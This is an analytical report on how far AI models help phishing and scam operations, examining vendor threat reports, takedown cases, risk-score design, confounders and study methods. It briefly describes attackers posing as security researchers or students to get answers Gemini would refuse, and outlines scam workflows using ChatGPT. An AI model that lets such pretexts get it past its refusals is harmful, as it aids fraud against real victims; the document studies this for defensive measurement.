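Phishing was also a small part of what these users wanted. The roughly 370 observations are less than 3% of the nearly 14,000 in Anthropic's slightly larger dataset. Most of the rest involved tasks such as writing malware, hiding it from security software and collecting data from computers.

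Verizon says the 44% "lines up" with the previous year's finding that AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled. A Mimecast article credited Anthropic with the doubling, probably because of this comparison, but Anthropic's data describe requests to a model rather than emails that reached a filter.

Verizon also tested whether attackers were using AI for anything unusual by counting, for each technique in its dataset, the malicious programs already known to perform it. The median technique had 55 such programs, and less than 2.5% of techniques had one or none. This is good evidence that attackers mostly wanted help with familiar methods. But phishing is among the most familiar methods, so AI could double phishing profits without making any technique in the dataset look rarer.

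### What the risk score measures

Anthropic gave each account in its analysis a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily. They also describe the highest-scoring accounts as those that AI helped most.

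The score is the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear bad intent, technical skill, links to known attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model capable of the requested harm; access through a coding tool or a programming interface |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement |

Guru and colleagues add these parts together. Risk formulas often multiply them, but then a zero in any part makes the total zero, and Guru and colleagues want someone who has built working malware to score high even with no known victim yet. They say the scores measure how concerning a case is and are "not predictions of whether an attack will be successful." This is a sensible way to decide which accounts investigators should examine first.

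The score is a poor measure of uplift because no part of it compares the attacker's results with what he would have achieved without the model. Suppose an experienced fraudster and a novice each steal $40,000 with the same AI-written email, but only the novice needed the model to write it. With invented scores, both might get 20 points for vulnerability and 20 for impact. If the experienced fraudster gets 25 points for threat and the novice gets 12, the experienced fraudster scores higher, 65 to 52, even though the model didn't increase the amount he stole.

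However, technical skill seems to have little effect on the published results. When Guru and colleagues removed it from the score, the ranking of the 832 accounts barely changed (rank correlation 0.96, where 1 means an identical order). The interface also made no detectable difference to an account's overall risk, even though coding tools add points to the score.

A change in the model's own capacity is a more likely problem. If Anthropic released a better model halfway through the year, a user who made the same requests as before could score higher. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an assumption), an average rise of only about six points would move the headline medium-or-higher share from 33.5% to 56.1%. Almost all of the change was also from low to medium, since Verizon reports that less than 1% of its 793 attackers were rated high or critical.

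Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that flag misuse, help find the accounts and supply part of the impact score, so changing them can affect both the sample and the ratings. Anthropic has since adjusted its detection to catch more of the techniques associated with high scores, so its next sample will probably contain more high-scoring accounts for that reason alone.

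The requests themselves give the upward trend some independent support. In the second half of the year, requests for help listing the accounts on a system rose by 8.9%, and requests for help automatically removing data rose by 6.2%. Attackers usually need such help after they have broken in. If AI's contribution is growing at that stage, the rising score is evidence about intrusions already under way but provides little evidence about deceptive messages.

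### Phishing cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's reports contain fewer numbers but more detail about deception. One group of banned accounts used ChatGPT in Korean to draft phishing emails, often about cryptocurrency, that looked like messages from government bodies or financial firms. The users also worked on fake "I'm not a robot" checks. Their activity overlapped with a known campaign against foreign embassies in South Korea, but OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in that campaign.

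The evidence of a link to real attacks is stronger for the Chinese-language accounts that drafted emails in several languages. The email address behind at least one of these ChatGPT accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that the users wanted "incremental efficiency in existing workflows" and that the model gave them no new offensive capability. It attributed their advantage to fluency, local style and persistence, with probably fewer language errors and faster corrections when something failed.

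A finding of "no new capability" offers limited reassurance, because an attack can do more harm without being novel. A group that sends the same kind of email to twice as many people in better Japanese could double its takings without using a new technique. "Incremental efficiency" is a judgement about the users' aims. OpenAI didn't measure how many emails they sent or how many recipients replied.

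### Scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria

The scam cases are similar. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably operating from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT mainly to translate, write messages and produce social media posts. The scam centre in Myanmar also used it to plan schedules and assign desks and dormitory places.

One Cambodian operation invited people to WhatsApp groups in which half a dozen investors seemed to be discussing their profits. The scammers had written all the messages in Chinese and had ChatGPT translate the whole conversation at once. A human translator could have done the same in 2019, so AI probably just lowered the cost of running the scam in another language.

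OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated case. A network that very likely operated from Cambodia bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men. Men who followed the link reached a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT continued the conversation, along with automated replies, and a "mentor" pressed each man to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers also used ChatGPT to compile daily reports that estimated how much they could take from each man in a final payment, which they called the "kill".

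This saving could increase harm, because handling replies limits how many victims a fraudster can manage. Even so, OpenAI judged that targeted advertising was a key factor in the scam's reach. It also warned that its evidence was too fragmentary to compare scams reliably.

The latest case is the network that WhatsApp flagged, which very likely operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. OpenAI disrupted it earlier in 2026 and published the case on 31 July. Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and impersonated police officers to demand fines. They used ChatGPT to translate conversations and to make images of forged passports, legal notices and trading screens. Some accounts contained records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned detention and escape. As in KK Park, the organisers seem to have used AI alongside workers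 they may have been holding against their will.

| Case | What the users did with ChatGPT | Evidence about victims |
|---|---|---|
| Korean-language accounts | Drafted phishing emails and worked on fake login checks | None |
| Chinese-language accounts | Drafted and localised phishing emails | An account's email address reportedly sent phishing |
| Fake dating service | Ran a chatbot, wrote advertisements and messages, compiled reports | Probably hundreds of victims a month, going by the scammers' own messages |
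| Fake law firms that promised to recover stolen money | Translated messages and forged lawyers' documents | Losses of thousands of dollars each, unverified; an FBI warning about the scam |
| Poipet network | Translated conversations and forged documents | Hundreds of targets; losses of thousands of dollars each, unverified |

Nearly all the evidence in the last column comes from what the scammers typed, and they had reasons to exaggerate. A worker reporting to a supervisor, for example, may overstate his results. The report on the dating scam gives estimates of hundreds of victims a month in one place and hundreds of targets at a time in another. These are very different measures of harm, because a "target" may be someone who replied once and never paid.

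OpenAI's report also appears to contain a conversion error in the only demand for money it documents. It reproduces a letter to a victim with a demand for 20.5 million rupiah, which OpenAI converts to $12,000. At roughly 16,500 rupiah to the dollar, the correct figure is about $1,200.

### Spotting scams with ChatGPT

OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. OpenAI has seen people use it to spot and avoid scams millions of times a month. If the number were three million, scammers would be using ChatGPT at least a million times a month.

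The estimate compares how often people use ChatGPT for scams with how often they use it to check for them, so it can't show whether ChatGPT prevents more fraud than it assists. A scammer can write one message with the model and send it to 10,000 people. Someone who pastes a suspicious text into ChatGPT may already have decided to ignore it, in which case the answer prevents no loss. But a single correct warning could keep someone from losing their life savings.

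OpenAI can count only the scam use that it recognises. If it recognised only half of scammers' requests, a measured ratio of three scam-checking requests to every scammer's request would really be 1.5. Worried users' requests are easy to identify because these users ask directly whether a message is a scam, while scammers have good reason to make their requests look ordinary.

### Google's reports

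Google can combine two kinds of evidence on attackers' use of AI, since it runs the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, which investigates intrusions. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase" in which attackers no longer used AI only to save time, referring to malware that queries an AI model while it runs. The February 2026 edition still described the benefit for social engineering as a gain in productivity.

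Most of the examples involve research on targets. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that one group used Gemini to look for email addresses and account details before a phishing campaign against Ukraine. iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025* reports that an Iranian group used it to study targets and invent suitable personas. In the German university experiment, personal details of this kind multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The effect in these campaigns could be larger or smaller, because state-backed groups already had the resources to research their targets by hand.

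By May 2026, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift towards "industrial-scale application" of models by attackers. This can be consistent with Mandiant's judgement that the breaches of 2025 weren't the direct result of AI, because attackers can use AI every day for work they would otherwise have done more slowly.

Google also found that some attackers posed as security researchers or as students in hacking competitions to get answers that Gemini would normally refuse to give. An analyst who sorted users by their stated purpose would misclassify these attackers as defenders.

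### CrowdStrike's 89%

CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) provides the most quoted growth figure, an 89% rise in "attacks by AI-enabled adversaries" between 2024 and 2025. The term refers to attackers who have integrated AI into their operations, so the figure includes attacks by these groups whether or not they used AI in them. If a group used a model to translate one fake web page into Ukrainian, all its other attacks could count as well.

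CrowdStrike's press release (2026) shortened this to "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", which applies "AI-enabled" to the attacks instead of the attackers. A reader would naturally assume that AI had played a part in each attack.

The number of attacks by AI-using groups could rise by 89% without any increase in total attacks. Suppose there are 100 groups that each carry out ten attacks a year. If 27 of them use AI in the first year and 51 in the second, attacks by AI-using groups rise from 270 to 510, while the total stays at 1,000.

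CrowdStrike reports that most of the attackers who had integrated AI increased their attack volume, so the rise seems to be more than a change of labels. To credit AI with the increase, we would need the growth rate for attackers who didn't use it. If their attacks had grown by 60%, compared with 89% for the AI-using groups, the AI-using groups' growth factor would be only 18% higher (1.89/1.60). A few busy groups may also account for most of the increase. Famous Chollima, a North Korean group whose members get remote jobs under false identities, is one of CrowdStrike's main examples of AI use, and its activity doubled in 2025.

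CrowdStrike is more restrained about AI's contribution, finding that it mainly enhances established methods and that less skilled attackers often make mistakes because they can't recognise errors in a model's output. It also examined malware that a Russian group had sent to Ukrainian officials by spear phishing. The malware queried a language model for commands, but CrowdStrike found it was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware.

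CrowdStrike (2026) reports a 15-fold rise in monthly attempts at device code phishing, in which the victim enters a code on a real login page and unknowingly approves the attacker's device. CrowdStrike attributes the rise to growing abuse of trusted login procedures. The rise isn't evidence of AI use, despite the release's headline, "AI is Now Embedded Across Modern Adversary Operations", because the method works with a short, plain message.

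### What happens out of sight

AI companies can't observe people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. DeepSeek, which users can host themselves, was one of the most discussed models in CrowdStrike's count of forum posts from 2025. Users mentioned ChatGPT far more often, but CrowdStrike attributes this mainly to its general popularity, so we can't tell from the posts which model criminals prefer. If strict enforcement drives attackers from ChatGPT to a private copy of another model, the number of bans will fall even though attackers use AI as much as before.

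If an attacker uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. For example, the Chinese-language phishers considered automating their work with DeepSeek, and OpenAI couldn't have observed any work they did there. Adding up different companies' totals can also count the same operation twice. OpenAI learned from an Anthropic report that both companies had banned the same propaganda operation.

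Attackers who escape detection probably differ from those who get caught, and they may be learning from published reports. Some Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT to remove long dashes, apparently because people online had started treating them as a sign of AI. Such a request can help investigators, but it makes the messages harder for anyone else to recognise as AI-written.

The largest gap in AI companies' evidence is what happens after the model answers, when the user may send the email unchanged, rewrite it or give up. In one unusual case, OpenAI got some evidence of what happened after a refusal. A user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

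This is about as close as a takedown report comes to observing Y₀, the result without AI. But the same reports mentioned locally run Chinese models, so the planners may have used one of those instead. The case shows that one company's refusal may make little difference when other models are available, but not what the planners could have done without any model. Propaganda may also differ from phishing in this respect.

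### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

Security companies make more money when customers are worried about attacks. CrowdStrike introduces the 89% figure in a foreword by its chief executive, who then argues that defenders must operate "at machine speed" and that the company's platform lets them do so. A figure showing that AI made little difference would be less useful for selling the platform.

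AI companies have mixed incentives to report misuse. Describing dangerous misuse can advertise how powerful a model is and how closely the company monitors it. It can also support a political argument, as when OpenAI presents its reports as part of building "democratic AI" against authoritarian rivals. But companies don't want customers or regulators to blame them for fraud. OpenAI stresses that its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, but this is less impressive because most of the attackers it describes asked for harmless-looking pieces and assembled them elsewhere.

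The reports may still be accurate, but admissions against a company's interest are more credible than claims that serve it. CrowdStrike, for example, gains nothing by conceding that a widely publicized piece of AI malware worked no better than ordinary malware. OpenAI gains little by disclosing that a customer with programming access to its models was helping to run the fake dating service.

Details that someone else can check are even stronger evidence. The FBI had separately warned the public about the fake law firms, so the scam probably reached real people. The email address that the Chinese-language phishers used for ChatGPT links their account to messages that somebody received, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT wrote those messages or whether they deceived anyone.

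## Other explanations for the trends, and the data needed to separate them

Records of real attacks don't include Y₀, the result the same attackers would have had without AI. Analysts usually substitute figures from before ChatGPT, which works only if nothing else that affects the result has changed since. A confounder is anything other than AI that changed over the same period and could have produced the same trend.

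Let O be the ratio of attacks after AI to attacks before it, A the part of that ratio due to AI, and C the part due to everything else. Then

O = A × C

Suppose successful attacks have risen by 10%, so O is 1.1. If other changes alone would have cut them by 20%, C is 0.8 and AI raised them by about 38% (1.1/0.8). If other changes alone would have raised them by 20%, C is 1.2 and AI lowered them by about 8% (1.1/1.2). An analyst who doesn't know C can't tell whether AI raised or lowered the number of successful attacks.

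### What else changed

The table shows how each confounder would mislead an analyst who credits AI with the whole change in an attack figure.

| Change | What it does | Estimate of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rented kits that defeat some login checks | More stolen passwords lead to intrusions | Too high |
| Better email filters | Fewer messages arrive, but filters record more of them | Too low from successes, too high from detected messages |
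| Wider multi-factor authentication | Fewer stolen passwords work | Too low |
| Cheap stolen personal data | Attackers can personalise messages more easily | Too high |
| Growth of scam compounds | More people work on fraud | Too high |
| New reporting rules | Cases appear in or move between categories | Either |
| A move to software flaws | Intruders have less need to phish | Too low |

Multi-factor authentication, which adds a second login check to the password, stops some attackers who have stolen a password, but kits such as Tycoon2FA help them get past it. Suppose phishers steal 1,000 passwords a month and multi-factor authentication protects 20% of the accounts, so 800 passwords work. If the protection spreads to 60% of accounts, only 400 work. If kits then defeat it on half of the protected accounts, the total rises to 700. If AI-written emails also increase the number of stolen passwords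 by 14%, about 800 work again, so an analyst who counts intrusions sees no change.

Nobody can correct for this with one national adoption figure, because protection is uneven. In Verizon's 2026 data, only 23% of the outside suppliers with missing or badly configured multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts had fully fixed the problem.

Filters also change what attackers send. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.9 million distinct phishing emails from June 2025 to June 2026 with an older collection. In fake invoices, the share of requests for the victim to make contact offline, for example by phone, rose from 6.7% in 2015 to 46.9% by 2025. A phone number gives a link scanner nothing to check, so better filters may have caused part of this shift. The shift would lower counts of phishing sites and raise phone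 fraud even if no attacker used AI.

*Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) provides good evidence that the supply of personal data affects fraud. It studies a change by Apple that let iPhone users stop apps from tracking them, comparing American zip codes with different shares of iPhone users. When 10% more people disallowed tracking, financial fraud complaints in the average zip code fell by about 3%. The study concerns data that companies collected and shared, but stolen data should matter in the same way. If leaks made personal details cheaper after 2022, personalised phishing would have had some of its success without language models.

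The growth of scam compounds is harder to classify. If a compound hires 50% more workers and each one steals as much as before, losses rise by 50% without AI. But machine translation may make it profitable to hire workers who can't write in the victims' language. In that case, the growth is partly an effect of AI, and an analyst who adjusts for the number of workers will subtract some of the uplift they want to measure.

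A change in reporting rules can look like a change in fraud. The FBI included AI figures in its annual report for the first time in April 2026, according to SAN's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?*, so a chart based on those reports would jump from zero to $893 million. Combining figures from different agencies can also create a false increase. SAN gives the Federal Trade Commission's total for reported fraud in 2025 as roughly $16 billion. The FBI's total for the same year was $20.9 billion, so an analyst who switched from the FTC's figures to the FBI's would show a rise of about 30% even if fraud had not changed.

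Software flaws became an easier way into organisations' systems just as language models improved. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on an American government list of known exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Intruders who exploit these flaws don't need to deceive anybody. If AI also speeds up these attacks (from months to hours, according to Verizon), it could reduce phishing while total harm rises.

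### Before-and-after series

The simplest way to look for AI's effect is to check whether a trend broke when ChatGPT appeared. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, did this with two public databases. Administrators use AbuseIPDB to report internet addresses involved in hacking, spam and other abuse. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams. For each one they fitted the equation

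Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃a + ε

Y is the number of reports in a week and t is the number of weeks since the series began. D is 0 before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 1 afterwards, a is the number of weeks since the release, and ε is random variation. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the release, β₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the release and that nothing else caused a break at that moment.

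| | Malicious internet addresses | Cryptocurrency scams |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
| Weekly reports expected at the release | ≈4.6 million | ≈950 |
| Jump at the release (β₂) | 1.12 million (≈24%) | 722 (≈76%) |
| Change in weekly trend (β₃) | −16,670, not statistically significant | +10 |

(Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published coefficients.)

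Both jumps are too large to be chance under this model, but ChatGPT is a doubtful explanation. Attackers needed time to learn to use it, so it is implausible that it raised the number of abusive addresses by a quarter almost at once. The AbuseIPDB series includes only one December, right after ChatGPT's release, so the model can't separate ChatGPT's effect from a yearly holiday rise. Organisations can also connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so its counts can rise when more of them join, as a security company's can when it gains customers.

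The cryptocurrency series may also reflect the bankruptcy of FTX, a large exchange, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The bankruptcy may have attracted scammers and made customers more likely to report them. Luu and Samuel adjusted for the price of Bitcoin, but that would account for only part of these effects. They warn against reading their results as proof of causation. Neither database separates phishing from other reports.

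Data from the security company Darktrace suggest the opposite. Fortune (2023) reports that Darktrace saw little change in the number of attempted attacks on its customers in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users. The share of phishing emails with malicious links fell from 22% to 14%, while the emails' average linguistic complexity rose by 17%. We would expect more complex language if attackers had started using ChatGPT, but a few large campaigns could also shift the average that much in a month.

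Researchers could test such results by refitting the equation with false release dates, such as June 2022. If similar jumps appear at those dates, the jump in November is weak evidence that the release had an effect.

### Comparing languages

Comparing a trend with one that AI affected less can remove the effect of shocks common to both. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. It compared the number of posts there with the number on four less affected sites, so a holiday week that lowered activity on all five would not count as an effect of ChatGPT.

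For phishing, researchers could compare languages. Suppose attacks in a language that few fraudsters could write before ChatGPT rise by 80%, while attacks in English rise by 30%. The ratio is 1.8/1.3, or 1.38, which suggests that AI raised attacks in the newly accessible language by 38%. The effects of better filters or new phishing kits cancel out if they changed attacks in both languages by the same percentage. But the 38% figure is valid only if, without AI, attacks in both languages would have changed at the same rate.

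Data from the years before ChatGPT can show whether the difference in growth predates it. Suppose attacks in the newly accessible language had grown by 60% in the year before the release and attacks in English by 20%. The ratio was then already 1.33, which leaves only about 4% of extra growth that AI could explain (1.38/1.33). Japan would be a poor test case because phishing reports there grew 17-fold between 2019 and 2022.

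The comparison also understates AI's full effect if AI raised attacks in English, because it measures only the extra benefit of removing a language barrier. If AI raised attacks in English by 10%, its full effect on attacks in the other language was 1.38 × 1.1, or about 1.52.

Filter accuracy also varies by language. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as a phishing filter. The model wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English and 30.6% in Bangla, and it caught 89% of the phishing emails in English and all of those in Bangla.

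Errors like these can reverse the result even if the error rates stay constant. Suppose a company screens 99,000 legitimate emails and 1,000 phishing emails in each language. This filter would flag about 3,270 emails in English and 31,290 in Bangla, most of them legitimate. If phishing then rose by 30% in English and 80% in Bangla, the number of flagged emails would rise by 8% in English but by less than 3% in Bangla. An analyst who compared the raw counts would wrongly conclude that attacks had grown faster in English.

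### Releases and bans

Another way to estimate what people do without AI is to study what happens when they suddenly lose access to it. Italy blocked ChatGPT in spring 2023, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used the ban to study programmers. According to Discover's *How Italy's Ban on ChatGPT Revealed That Coders Already Rely On It*, the data covered 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and two other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then returned to normal, probably because they had found ways around the ban.

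That result depends on the measure of output. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at whether a programmer published a new software release on a given day. Among programmers affiliated with an organisation, they found no systematic effect on total activity.

When an AI company bans a large group of attackers on one day, researchers could track those attackers' phishing emails or websites before and after the ban and compare them with those of similar attackers who kept their accounts. This assumes that the company didn't choose the date because attacks were peaking, in which case they would have fallen anyway. It also assumes that the two groups would have behaved alike without the ban.

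The Italian case shows why such a study would need daily data. A 50% drop that lasts two days lowers a 30-day total by only 3.3%, which would be too small to detect in the monthly counts that Microsoft publishes.

If banned attackers switch to another model within two days, the lasting change in their results shows only how much more the first model helped them than its replacement. The brief drop before they switch is more informative about AI as a whole, but it may understate AI's effect because attackers can keep sending messages they have already written.

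A new model's release is less useful than a ban for measuring AI's effect, because attackers adopt a model gradually and companies release models so often that the months after one release are also the months before another. The periods before and after ChatGPT's release are easier to tell apart, but that is only one event.

### The same attack with and without AI

Comparing two versions of the same message avoids most of the confounders, because both versions face the same defences at the same time. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) took known phishing emails in English, had language models rephrase them, and ran both versions through filters that included Gmail's and Proofpoint's. The filters detected the originals extremely well but had difficulty detecting the rephrased versions.

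This is good evidence that rewording helped these emails get past the filters, but not that AI had to do the rewording. The originals came from public collections that filter makers may have used to train their products, so any new wording might have got past a filter trained on the old one. Testing a third version, reworded by a person, would separate the two explanations.

The German university experiment shows how testing AI-written and human-written emails at the same time can prevent a false conclusion about AI. In the university's two phishing exercises in 2024, 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients clicked. Czybik and colleagues modelled their generic human-written email closely on the 2024 emails, but only 4.1% clicked. They suggest that staff had become more alert, or that more people were on holiday or had inactive accounts. Their generic AI email drew clicks from 3.7%. If they had sent only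 that email, a comparison with 2024 would have suggested that AI made phishing roughly 40% less effective. The human-written email sent in the same exercise showed that most of the fall had nothing to do with AI.

Czybik and colleagues also list three earlier experiments on generic AI-written emails, each with more than 9,000 recipients. In one, at another university, the AI-written emails were about as effective as human-written ones. In another, across organisations of different sizes, the AI-written emails were more effective than traditional phishing in some cases. These results agree reasonably well with the German finding that AI authorship alone adds little.

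An email-security company could compare AI-written and human-written phishing emails from real attacks, without sending any itself. It would look for campaigns in which a sender used both, with the same link and similar recipients. This assumes that the sender didn't choose the AI version for harder or easier targets, and that the company can tell the versions apart.

The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the click rate from 4% to 6%, researchers need about 1,900 recipients per version. To detect a rise in successful frauds from 0.10% to 0.12% of delivered messages, they need about 430,000 per version. No university can run an experiment that big, but a large email provider handles that many phishing messages in minutes.

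### Records that nobody keeps

Incident reports have no routine field for AI use. Verizon's coding scheme, VERIS, sorts attackers' actions into malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. It codes a deceptive email as a social action whether a person or an AI wrote it. Adding a field would be easy because the scheme is openly published, but filling it in would be harder because most victims don't know whether AI was involved. The field would need at least three values (evidence of AI, evidence against it, and unknown) so that cases nobody checked aren't recorded as cases without AI. It would also need a note of what the evidence was.

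Databases of AI incidents don't fill the gap. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects press coverage of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails*, records news about the study by Hao and colleagues as an incident. An AI system wrote both the entry's summary and the reason for labelling the news an incident. The entry also repeats the mistake of applying the 51% figure for spam to malicious emails. An analyst who counted entries would count a study of hundreds of thousands of emails as one incident, and might count a single fraud the same way.

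Companies also have no shared definition of "AI-generated". If a model wrote 50 of 1,000 phishing emails from scratch, translated 150 and corrected 200, the AI share is 5%, 20% or 40%, depending on whether the analyst counts only the first group, adds the translations, or adds the corrections too. To make their figures comparable, companies would need to publish a separate count for each group.

They would also need to specify which part of the email they examined. Park and colleagues found PDF files in about 139,000 of the emails they studied, and these emails had much shorter message text because the story was in the PDF. An AI-text detector that reads only the body of such an email may have almost no text to analyse.

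Security companies publish counts of attacks but seldom the denominators, such as the number of mailboxes protected and emails screened. Researchers need these figures for each month and language, along with the dates on which the company changed its detection rules. Collections of reported emails also lack denominators. Park and colleagues received 3.8 million reports and kept 2.9 million after removing duplicates and incomplete emails. This filtering makes sense for a study of content, but the remaining emails no longer show how often attackers sent each message. No such collection shows how many recipients ignored a message.

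AI companies' takedown reports usually omit whether the banned users' scams succeeded. A company could give police or banks the email addresses and payment accounts that appear in a banned user's requests, and they could check these against victims' complaints. Researchers would then learn how many banned users were linked to a known loss without reading any conversations.

Researchers have the least data on text messages, phone calls and private messaging. An email collection can record the phone number in a fake invoice but not the call that follows, and with end-to-end encryption even the messaging company can't read the conversation. Users can supply some of the missing data. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* invites people to paste a suspicious message into ChatGPT or upload a screenshot. These submissions could show which stories scammers use on these channels, but not how common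 or successful those stories are, because only people who are already suspicious submit them.

### Berkeley's network model

Jackson and colleagues propose combining the incomplete evidence rather than waiting for better records. Their plan, published in January 2026 by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, would model phishing risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a few possible states, and a table gives the probability of each state for every combination of states of the variables that influence it.

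An invented network shows how this works. Let 40% of phishing emails be polished and 60% crude. Filters let through 12% of the polished ones and 8% of the crude ones, and employees open 30% and 20% of those that arrive. The probability that an employee opens a given email is then

0.4 × 0.12 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.0144 + 0.0096 = 2.4%

If no emails were polished, the probability that an employee opens an email would be 0.08 × 0.2, or 1.6%. In the network it is 2.4%, so polish accounts for a 50% increase. The network can also be used to calculate the probability that an opened email was polished, which is 0.0144/0.024, or 60%.

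Jackson and colleagues group their variables under four ways in which AI could help attackers, each with matching defences.

| Variable | Data on attackers | Data on defences |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic content | Model tests; attempts to get around refusals | Tests of filters and of detectors for synthetic content |
| Targeting and personalisation | Model tests; threat intelligence | Filters' loss of accuracy on personalised messages; studies of retrained staff |
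| Automated infrastructure | Tests of planning and tool use; prices of criminal AI services | Time to contain an attack; how often defenders update their detection models |
| Volume and scope | Past attack counts; studies of uplift at different skill levels | Models' refusal rates; the cost of defences and the chance that people use them properly |

Where data are scarce, experts supply the network's probabilities, and each estimate counts as a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 20% of recipients will open a certain kind of email, and the researchers give this estimate the weight of 50 observations, equivalent to 10 openings out of 50. If a field test then finds 30 openings out of 100, the combined estimate is 40 out of 150, or 27%. The expert's estimate matters less as more field data arrive.

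The plan's main advantage is that it forces people to state their assumptions. A sceptic can change one number, such as the filters' success rate against polished emails, and see how much the result depends on it. The network can also include confounders as separate variables, so an improvement in filters need not be mistaken for a failure of AI to help attackers.

A network can't be used to isolate AI's effect if its inputs already mix that effect with others. Jackson and colleagues cite a 311% rise in APWG's count of phishing attacks between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, from 274,681 to 1,130,393. The count had already passed a million in early 2022, so nearly 90% of the rise came before ChatGPT. Entering the whole 311% as growth due to AI would produce a precise estimate that greatly overstates AI's effect.

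Jackson and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They built only small "toy" models and found no standard method for turning a model's test results into probabilities. Simple states such as "success" and "failure" leave out partial successes. Experts often disagree, industry reports may exaggerate phishing to increase sales, and the network needs constant revision as attacks change. Nobody can fully validate the network, because there is no objective dataset on the risks it is meant to predict. The phishing example also stops when an employee opens a malicious email, several steps before any loss.

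### Sharing data without exposing victims

Jackson and colleagues call for investment in high-quality incident data and for standard scales of likelihood and impact. Parts of such a system already exist. For example, Verizon pools breach records, and APWG reviews suspected phishing emails that its members submit to a central collection. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which supplied the forum data for Hughes and colleagues, shares its data with academic researchers under a licence between their institution and the University of Cambridge, but doesn't release it publicly.

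Privacy is the most serious objection. Phishing arrives in personal and company mailboxes, and Park and colleagues write that privacy concerns severely limit collecting and releasing such emails. They removed recipients' addresses and other identifying details before using a commercial language model to classify the text. But removing personal details from a tailored email also removes the evidence that it was tailored. For personalised phishing and BEC, it would be safer for the email company to run an agreed analysis on its own systems and share only the totals.

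Cost is a weaker objection, because researchers don't need to examine every incident. If investigators looked closely for AI use in a random sample of 500 phishing cases and found it in 14%, the sampling error would be about three percentage points either way. Cases with too little evidence to tell would add uncertainty, but a few hundred careful investigations would still be more informative than a mandatory box that thousands of victims fill in by guessing.

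Attackers will also read whatever defenders publish. Czybik and colleagues note that a filter could have caught their emails by the reused sender names, but that real attackers can keep changing such details. If researchers published a list of signs of AI writing, attackers would learn what to delete, and the next year's figures would show a false decline. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping their detection methods and test emails under a licence like Cambridge's. Monthly totals by language and type of fraud, published after a few months' delay, would be of very little use to attackers.
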